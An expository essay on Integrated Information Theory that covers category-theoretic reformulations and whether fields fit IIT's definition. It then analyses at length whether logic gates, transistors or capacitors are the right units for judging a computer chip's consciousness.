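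Category theory also shows where the classical and quantum versions differ. The general recipe, applied to classical probability, gives only what Tull and Kleiner call a toy model of IIT 3.0. To find a mechanism's effect on several units, IIT 3.0 itself copies the mechanism's state, runs the dynamics separately for each of those units with fresh noise, and multiplies the results. This method doesn't carry over to quantum systems, because the no-cloning theorem rules out a process that copies every quantum state. This is why the 2018 version finds an effect of B in the COPY-XOR gate where classical IIT finds none.

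Tull and Kleiner regard their work as a first step. They place almost no conditions on repertoires and would like axioms that leave only one possible choice of repertoires in each physical theory. They would also like IIT to be a functor, a map that preserves both objects and the relationships between them. At present, the theory assigns an experience to each system separately. If it were a functor, the relationship between two systems, such as one being a coarser description of the other, would determine how their experiences are related. Such a rule could be used in IIT to compare grains, but the paper does not provide one.

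### Starting from the structure of experience

In 2016, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Shigeru Taguchi and Hayato Saigo applied category theory to IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure. According to *A relational approach to consciousness* (Tsuchiya and Saigo, 2021), they suggested describing the structure of experience as one category and the structure of information as another, then examining how similar the two are. This project doesn't extend IIT to new kinds of physical systems.

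Northoff, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2019), in *Mathematics and the Brain*, interpret IIT as a functor from networks to informational structures, where the arrows between networks are manipulations such as cuts. They think it is far too strong to call an informational structure identical to an experience. At most, they expect the two to be isomorphic, meaning that each can be translated into the other and back without losing anything. For example, the sets {a, b, c} and {1, 2, 3} are isomorphic even though letters are not numbers. This claim is substantially weaker than strong IIT, because an isomorphism leaves open what the experience itself is. Northoff and colleagues also warn that category theory alone is very unlikely to solve IIT's problems of calculation.

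Describing experience as a category is already difficult. Tsuchiya and Saigo take the colours of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine as objects, and draw an arrow between two of them if they look nearly indistinguishable. Arrows in a category must combine, so if the sunset resembles the crayon and the crayon resembles the wine, the sunset has to resemble the wine. But in a row of colour patches that changes gradually from red to orange, each patch can look the same as the next while the two ends look different. Tsuchiya and Saigo acknowledge this and refer to a more flexible kind of category in which similarity has degrees.

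They hope to use the Yoneda lemma, which implies that an object's relations to all the other objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism. One could then characterise the experience of red entirely by how it relates to other experiences. Researchers could compare this characterisation with the structures IIT calculates, but only for people who can report how their experiences compare.

*Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (Phillips and Tsuchiya, 2024) reformulates the axioms of IIT 4.0 as "universal mapping properties", conditions that single out one object by its relation to all the others. For example, zero is the only natural number that is less than or equal to every natural number. Kleiner and Tull had suggested using such properties to make cores unique.

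However, defining something by a universal property doesn't guarantee that it exists. The numbers below 1 have no largest member, and φ may likewise have no maximum over ever finer grains. A universal property also wouldn't automatically resolve ties. If we order purviews only by their φ, two tied purviews count as isomorphic and therefore as essentially the same. But in the circuit of an AND gate and an OR gate, the choice between tied purviews changes Φ, so the ordering would have to include more than φ.

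Three other recent papers move further from IIT's physics, and none makes phi well-defined for a field. *Category theory in consciousness science* (2024) uses IIT to illustrate what it calls the "correlational project" and argues that going beyond that project requires a better mathematical description of experience. *Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) uses functors to model how information passes from many unconscious processes into a much smaller short-term memory. Prentner (2026), in *Categorical AI phenomenology*, asks whether computers could have a perspective of their own, and begins with a network of possible experiences and the transitions between them. Prentner thinks a system that only alternates between two states has too little structure for us to say whether it is minimally conscious.

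### Whether a field meets the conditions

A classical electromagnetic field meets some of the requirements of the general definition. Each configuration of the field is a state, and Maxwell's equations determine its trajectory if we know the charges and what happens at the boundaries. But the limit in the distant future is no more useful than it was for the copying pair, because light in a perfectly mirrored box never reaches a steady state and light in an ordinary room soon disappears.

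The other conditions are harder to meet. The definition requires a finite number of subsystems, but even a small region contains infinitely many smaller regions. Kleiner and Tull suggest a way to allow infinitely many subsystems but do not work it out. With infinitely many, there might be no smallest loss, or the smallest loss might always be zero. If cutting off a thinner slice of the field causes a smaller loss, ever thinner slices could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

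A field also lacks a uniform measure. Kleiner and Tull say that one exists for all relevant classical theories, which is reasonable for a finite number of particles but not for fields. With n independent quantities, doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ. A field has infinitely many such quantities, so if the smaller cube has any volume, the larger one has infinite volume. Their remedy of averaging over a finite region therefore fails too. Physicists use non-uniform distributions over fields, such as the one for thermal equilibrium, but using that one would require a reason for choosing a particular temperature.

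Cuts are a problem because the values of a smooth field must match where two regions meet, and replacing one region with independent noise breaks this match. Noise that is independent at every point also has no gradient, and Maxwell's equations depend on how the field changes from one point to the next. Tull and Kleiner allow systems that can be divided forever without reaching elementary parts, which suits a field better than a list of units does. But every division must produce two parts whose states can be chosen independently, and adjoining regions of a quantum field do not meet this condition either.

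Fitting fields into Kleiner and Tull's definition would require a baseline to replace uniform noise, a cut that respects the field equations, a distance between configurations, and a proof that the required minima and maxima exist. Dividing the field into a finite grid with a finite number of levels would satisfy the definition immediately, provided that the next state depends only on the present one. But the result would be an ordinary IIT network, built on a grid that the physics does not determine.

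### Many instances and no way to choose

Kleiner and Tull show that the form of IIT does not require binary units, but they do not establish which units are real. In the process version, a system consists of an object, its dynamics and a set of permitted divisions, so the parts must be specified before the theory is applied.

The Φ of the copying pair depends on which units we use to describe it. Instead of A and B, we can use A and a unit D that is on when A and B differ. At the next step, A is on if exactly one of A and D was on, and D stays as it was. D influences A, but A never influences D, so IIT 3.0 gives this one-way network a Φ of zero, compared with 1 for the original description. Both descriptions contain the same information and predict the same behaviour, and both satisfy the general definition.

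General forms of this kind are common in physics. Hamilton's equations describe how any mechanical system moves, given a formula for its energy, and they also cover many hypothetical systems. Experiments show which formula is right for a real system. IIT has no comparable test for its choice of units, repertoires and distances, because nobody can independently measure how conscious a pair of copying units is.

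The remaining option is to derive these choices from the axioms. Barrett and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that anyone who revised the algorithm to be well-defined and compatible with physics would still have to prove that it was the only one consistent with the axioms. Kleiner and Tull's definition precisely specifies the alternatives that such a proof would have to rule out, but so far it has increased their number.

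## A computer chip described as binary units and as matter

IIT seems easy to apply to a computer chip because engineers have already divided the chip into units. They design it as a network of logic gates, and the circuit diagram determines the table of transition probabilities. Tononi's group uses such diagrams to argue that ordinary computers are not conscious. Whether the argument applies to real computers depends on whether logic gates are the right units for a piece of silicon.

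### A computer made of 117 gates

In the preprint of their 2015 paper, Tononi and Koch wrote that they suspected a physical computer would split into many small complexes with low Φ, because each part of a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this by calculation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They designed a small computer on paper, programmed it to simulate an even smaller network, and applied IIT to both.

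*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer of 117 binary units that simulates a network of four, P, Q, R and S. The computer is arranged like a conventional stored-program computer. Four data registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and the program contains the network's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, uses the current state to look up the next state in that table. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the network, but both go through the same sequence of states.

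The four-unit network forms a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and splits into 24 complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) add in *Only what exists can cause* that these small complexes, which they call "dust", include memory registers and the clock.

Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a different four-unit network, which follows Rule 110. This network's causal structure differed substantially from that of the first, but the computer's stayed much the same. They conclude that a computer might simulate even the neurons of a brain without having that brain's experience. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), silicon could still support consciousness, because an artificial brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious.

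### What the calculation assumes about gates

The study treats each gate as an indivisible unit with two states. All the gates update together, each by a fixed rule. Nobody built the computer or measured its voltages, so *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes it as a toy model of a standard computer.

Marshall and colleagues say that getting the transition table is not a major obstacle for artificial systems, because it follows from the architecture and update rules. A table derived this way matches what an experimenter would measure only if the hardware does nothing relevant beyond what those rules describe. Chip makers test for correct outputs, which is a much weaker condition than this.

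The 2026 cap on φ_s by Mayner and colleagues causes another problem. If the gates never make errors, every set of gates in the computer has a φ_s of zero, and so does the four-unit network that the computer simulates. The contrast between the computer and the network would then disappear at the level of individual gates. The group plans to add randomness to both in future studies, which could restore the contrast.

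Error-free gates may not qualify as basic units. Tononi and colleagues say that the smallest units must make a difference to themselves and have an alternative state with a probability above zero, whatever their inputs. An ideal AND gate that receives signals only from other gates meets neither requirement. A physical transistor might come closer, because it is noisy and its charge lasts for some time.

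### A transistor and a memory cell

A typical transistor in a chip has two contacts, the source and the drain, joined by a short channel of silicon. A thin insulator separates the channel from a control electrode above it. In one common type, a positive voltage on this electrode draws electrons into the channel, which lets current flow between the contacts.

A transistor's current has no sharp boundary between on and off. Below the threshold voltage, at room temperature, each 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage reduces the current at most tenfold. A 300-millivolt drop therefore reduces it by a factor of at most 100,000, and some current still flows.

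Two transistors of opposite types form an inverter, a gate whose output is high when its input is low, and vice versa. Two inverters that drive each other can store a bit, because one side stays high and the other low as long as the power is on. Further transistors connect this *static* memory cell to the rest of the chip.

If the cell is treated as two ideal gates, it is the earlier copying pair with both signals inverted. Its φ_s is 2 ibits under the 2023 formula and zero under the 2026 revision. But the physical cell does not update in steps. If an experimenter forces both sides low and then releases them, both outputs begin to rise together. Noise and small differences between the transistors then determine which side ends up high.

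| Starting state | Next state according to the diagram | State after the physical cell settles |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 00 | 11 | 01 or 10 |
| 11 | 00 | 01 or 10 |

According to the diagram, a cell that starts at 00 switches back and forth forever. If the sides of the physical cell are perfectly matched, it settles into 01 or 10 with equal probability. Averaged over the four starting states, the physical cell's chance of ending at 01 is 1/2, compared with 1/4 in the diagram. A physical cell already at 01 therefore specifies log₂ 2 = 1 ibit about its next state, while the diagram gives 2 ibits.

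The physical table also violates IIT's requirement that, given the present state, each unit's next state be independent of the others' next states. When the cell starts at 00, its two sides always end up opposite. To avoid this, an analyst could treat the whole cell as one unit or follow its voltages in much shorter steps. Either way, the two inverters the designer drew would no longer be two binary units.

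### How many levels a capacitor has

The main memory of most computers uses *dynamic* cells, each with one transistor and one capacitor. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to rewrite each cell many times a second.

A capacitor of 10 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁴ farads) at 1 volt holds a charge of 10⁻¹⁴ coulombs. Dividing this by the charge of one electron, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives about 62,000 electrons. When the transistor connects the capacitor to a wire, heat makes the voltage fluctuate by a typical amount of

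√(kT/C) ≈ 0.64 millivolts,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. This corresponds to about 40 electrons. The range from 0 to 1 volt is about 1,550 times as wide as the noise, so the capacitor has roughly that many distinguishable levels.

The number of levels depends on what counts as distinguishable. Levels one noise width apart are easy to confuse. At six noise widths apart, a reading is wrong only about once in 370 times, but only about 260 levels remain. However, once the transistor disconnects the capacitor, the capacitor's charge changes only through leakage, so the exact number of electrons can stay the same for a while.

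| Description of the capacitor | Levels | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Logical 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Voltages six noise widths apart | 260 | 8.0 |
| Voltages one noise width apart | 1,550 | 10.6 |
| Exact number of electrons | 62,000 | 15.9 |

These figures give the capacitor's information capacity, whereas IIT measures what its present state specifies about its next one. The number of electrons almost certainly stays the same over a nanosecond, so the capacitor copies its own state nearly perfectly. Under the 2023 formula, the capacitor treated as a single unit has 1 ibit in the logical description and about 15.9 ibits if we count electrons. IIT selects the grain with the highest φ_s, so it would favour counting electrons over reading the stored bit.

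Under the 2026 formula, a perfect copy has a φ_s of zero in both descriptions. Suppose instead that leakage and noise leave the capacitor with any of five neighbouring numbers of electrons, all equally likely. Its intrinsic differentiation is then log₂ 5 = 2.3 ibits, and its present state specifies 1/5 × log₂(62,000/5) = 2.7 ibits. φ_s is the smaller of the two, 2.3 ibits. Mayner and colleagues found that a single binary unit that imperfectly copies itself reaches at most 0.427 ibits, when it keeps its state with a probability of 0.744. The finer description can therefore have the higher φ_s under the revised formula as well.

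The stored bit would not be the basic description even if, as a proponent could object, IIT builds every system from binary units. A capacitor with 62,000 levels would then not be one unit, and would have to consist of smaller binary parts, such as places that an electron either occupies or does not.

### How an output acts back on an input

In the diagram of an inverter, the input affects the output, but the output does not affect the input. In a silicon inverter, the control electrode and drain of each transistor also form a small capacitor, which pushes charge back onto the input wire when the output voltage changes.

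Suppose the capacitance between the output and the input is 0.1 femtofarads, and everything else connected to the input wire adds 1.9. If the output falls by 1 volt, the input voltage drops by

0.1/(0.1 + 1.9) × 1 volt = 50 millivolts.

The circuit that drives the input then restores its voltage, typically within tens of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Other effects reach further. For example, many gates share power lines, so the supply voltage can dip across a whole region when they switch together.

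At the level of bits, the effect on φ_s is negligible. An input that drops from 1 volt to 0.95 still counts as on. Suppose its chance of ending up off is 10⁻²⁰ when the output starts low, and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ when the output starts high and falls. If a cut replaces the output's signal with a coin flip, that chance becomes 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The cut removes only about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ ibits on the effect side.

The same 50 millivolts can matter a lot at the level of voltages. Thermal noise on a wire with a capacitance of 2 femtofarads is about 1.4 millivolts, so the output moves the input by about 35 times the noise. If we divide the input voltage into levels as wide as the noise, the input lands on its most likely level with a probability of about 0.4. That level depends on whether the output started high or low, so replacing the output with a coin flip halves this probability, a loss of 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 0.4 ibits.

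The influence also depends on the time step, as it is clear after ten picoseconds but has largely disappeared after a nanosecond, roughly one tick of a fast clock. A circuit can therefore have signals that run only forward at the timescale of its clock but influences in both directions at a shorter timescale. These calculations cover only one cut on the effect side, and other cuts or the cause side could give a lower φ_s. But they show that the back-action is not necessarily tiny at every grain.

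### The designer's description

In a 1-volt circuit, a designer might count anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 as 1. Voltages in between count as neither, although every wire passes through them when it switches. An analysis of consciousness that begins with these two ranges includes a choice the designer made for computing. According to IIT, an experience exists for the system itself, so such a choice should not affect the result.

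Part of this objection is harmless to IIT. An engineer could call the low voltage 1 and the high voltage 0, and every AND gate would then be described as an OR gate. The silicon and φ_s would stay the same, because consistently renaming the states does not change any probabilities.

The number and boundaries of a flash memory cell's states depend on how the controller uses the cell. The same cell can store one bit, with two charge levels, or four bits, with sixteen. If IIT took its units from the designer's description, new control software could change the number of states IIT assigns to the cell without changing the cell's charge. This would conflict with IIT's requirement that its units and states not depend on an observer.

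The best defence of the binary description is that the two states are sometimes physical. An inverter pushes intermediate voltages towards one end of the range, and a static memory cell returns to one of its two stable states after a small disturbance. An experimenter could discover both states without seeing the circuit diagram. A dynamic cell's capacitor, by contrast, is no more stable at 0 or 1 volt than at 0.6, and only the surrounding circuitry reads its charge as a bit. The objection to the binary description is therefore stronger for dynamic cells than for inverters and static cells.

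The binary description is incomplete even for a static cell, which has two stable states, because the cell's voltages fluctuate around each state and those fluctuations affect the neighbouring wires. IIT has to show that the binary description has more intrinsic causal power than the finer ones, not just that it is a natural way to describe the cell.

### How a group of parts can qualify as one unit

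*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that IIT specifies how to divide up the world before applying its measure. Proponents can therefore answer that they need not accept the designer's units. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) rejects the assumption that causal power belongs only to the smallest elements and proposes calculating it at each level.

William Marshall and others in Tononi's group developed this answer in *Intrinsic Units* (2024). To treat a group of small parts as one larger unit, an analyst first sets aside the parts' connections outside the system. The analyst then follows the parts over one or more small time steps, averages over the background, and combines their detailed states into the states of the larger unit. Only then can the analyst test whether the group is more integrated than any system inside it, as IIT requires of a larger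 unit.

The smallest example in the 2024 analysis has two parts, A and B, that behave roughly like AND gates. Each is on at the next step with probability 1 − p if both are on now, and with a probability close to p otherwise. A and B can also be grouped into one larger unit, which counts as on only when both are on. With p = 0.05, the larger unit had a higher φ_s than the pair.

In the 2025 preprint of their revision, Mayner and colleagues repeated the calculation with the new formula. The larger unit now has the higher φ_s only if p is above 0.096, so at p = 0.05 the pair has the higher value. The two parts and their behaviour are unchanged, but the result is now two units instead of one. A rule for finding a system's real units is not very informative about transistors if it is this sensitive to the formula.

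Ordinary logic gates can also fail the test. On a chip, an AND gate usually consists of a NAND gate followed by an inverter. In the ideal diagram, signals pass only from the NAND gate to the inverter, so the network's φ_s is zero and it fails the test as Mayner and colleagues summarise it. An AND gate might still qualify because of the physical back-action between its transistors, but the calculation would then have to include the physics that the diagram leaves out.

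### Whether anyone has tested a transistor

Findlay and colleagues looked for larger units in their 117-gate computer, such as groups of gates that act as a single component. Marshall and colleagues report that no such grouping reproduced the causal structure of the simulated network. The larger units did not match the computer's functions, and much of the computer's activity had to pass through bottlenecks. This is a strength of the study because it answers the objection that the gates might be too fine a description.

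But the search only went upwards from the gates, so it did not test whether voltages, electrons or fields would give a higher φ_s. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has run the IIT algorithm on any real physical system, so nobody has shown that a transistor qualifies as a binary unit.

Such a calculation would be far beyond any computer. If we describe the capacitor as 62,000 places that can each hold an electron or be empty, it has 2⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Its transition table would need a row for each state, and the number of rows would have more than 18,000 digits, even without the transistor, the wire or any neighbouring cell.

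Tononi and colleagues derive their assumption of discrete units from IIT's definition of existence, not from physics. Even if the assumption is right, it does not show that gates are the correct units.

### Whether tiny values would change the verdict

Since physical interactions go both ways, the φ_s of a real chip is probably not exactly zero. Under the 2023 formula, this might not matter. If a memory cell has a φ_s of 2 ibits and the whole chip has 10⁻²⁰, the exclusion postulate rules out the chip as a whole, so the verdict would be the same as if its φ_s were zero.

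Under the 2026 formula, nearly perfect memory cells also have tiny φ_s values. A cell that loses its state with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ per step has a differentiation of about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ ibits, and its φ_s cannot exceed that. It is therefore no longer clear that a single cell has a higher φ_s than the whole chip. The verdict would depend on comparing extremely small numbers that nobody has calculated.

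Differentiation also grows with size when parts make errors independently. A billion such cells would together have a billion times as much differentiation as one, although the weakest cut would still limit the φ_s of the whole. If the chip did have a higher φ_s than every system it overlaps with, it would count as one conscious system under IIT however small that φ_s was, because there is no minimum φ_s in the theory. Its Φ could still be much larger than its φ_s.

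At finer grains, the values may not be tiny, as the 0.4 ibits from the back-action example illustrate. This does not make it likely that a chip has a rich experience, because its strongest influences are mostly local, and the arguments about bottlenecks and small numbers of connections may still hold for the silicon. But the zero from the circuit diagram cannot settle the question, and those arguments would have to be made again for voltages and charges.

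### The same chip under other theories

Barrett's hypothesis would apply to the electromagnetic field throughout the chip rather than to a list of its bits. A transistor can have 1 volt across an insulator 2 nanometres thick, which produces a field of 5 × 10⁸ volts per metre, about 50 times the field across a neuron's membrane. However, a strong field is not necessarily an integrated one, and the hypothesis still lacks a formula for integration. It also does not restrict complex fields to living cells, so it leaves open whether a chip has experience.

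The 117-gate computer and the four-gate network it simulates would both fall short of McFadden's standard of integration in space, whereas Findlay and colleagues find integration in the four-gate network. McFadden also requires that the field influence matter, and the field in a chip does this, because every field-effect transistor works by using an electric field to move charges in its channel. If the chip is not conscious, the reason would have to be that its fields act on separate channels without combining information across the chip, and McFadden has no measure of how much combination is enough.

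The quantum version by Albantakis, Prentner and Durham could in principle give a φ value for a few chosen parts of the chip, such as two places an electron can occupy. Because of the gaps already described, it cannot yet show whether those parts form one conscious system, or compare the chip's electrons with its logic gates. Marshall and colleagues suggest quantum computers as a future application because entanglement might add another kind of integration, but they report no results for one.

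They also say that IIT does not treat space or time as fundamental, and that the physical basis of an experience may not follow spatial boundaries in any simple way. This makes units harder to find, because if a unit need not be a compact piece of silicon, the candidates include combinations of charges from distant parts of the chip as well as transistors and cells.

### Chips without binary neurons

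Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. These machines lack the central bottlenecks of an ordinary computer, so they might form larger complexes. The group again plans to derive the transition table from the design and suggests using the BrainScaleS system for simulations.

The choice of units is harder to avoid with BrainScaleS, whose artificial neurons are analogue circuits. In each circuit, a continuous voltage on a capacitor represents the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and the circuit sends a pulse when this voltage crosses a threshold. An analyst could record only whether each circuit is sending a pulse, but two silent circuits may be at different voltages, and the one closer to the threshold will fire sooner. The binary description therefore has memory, since the time of the last pulse helps to predict the next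 one. Including the voltage removes at least some of this memory, but the analyst then has to decide how many levels to divide the voltage into.
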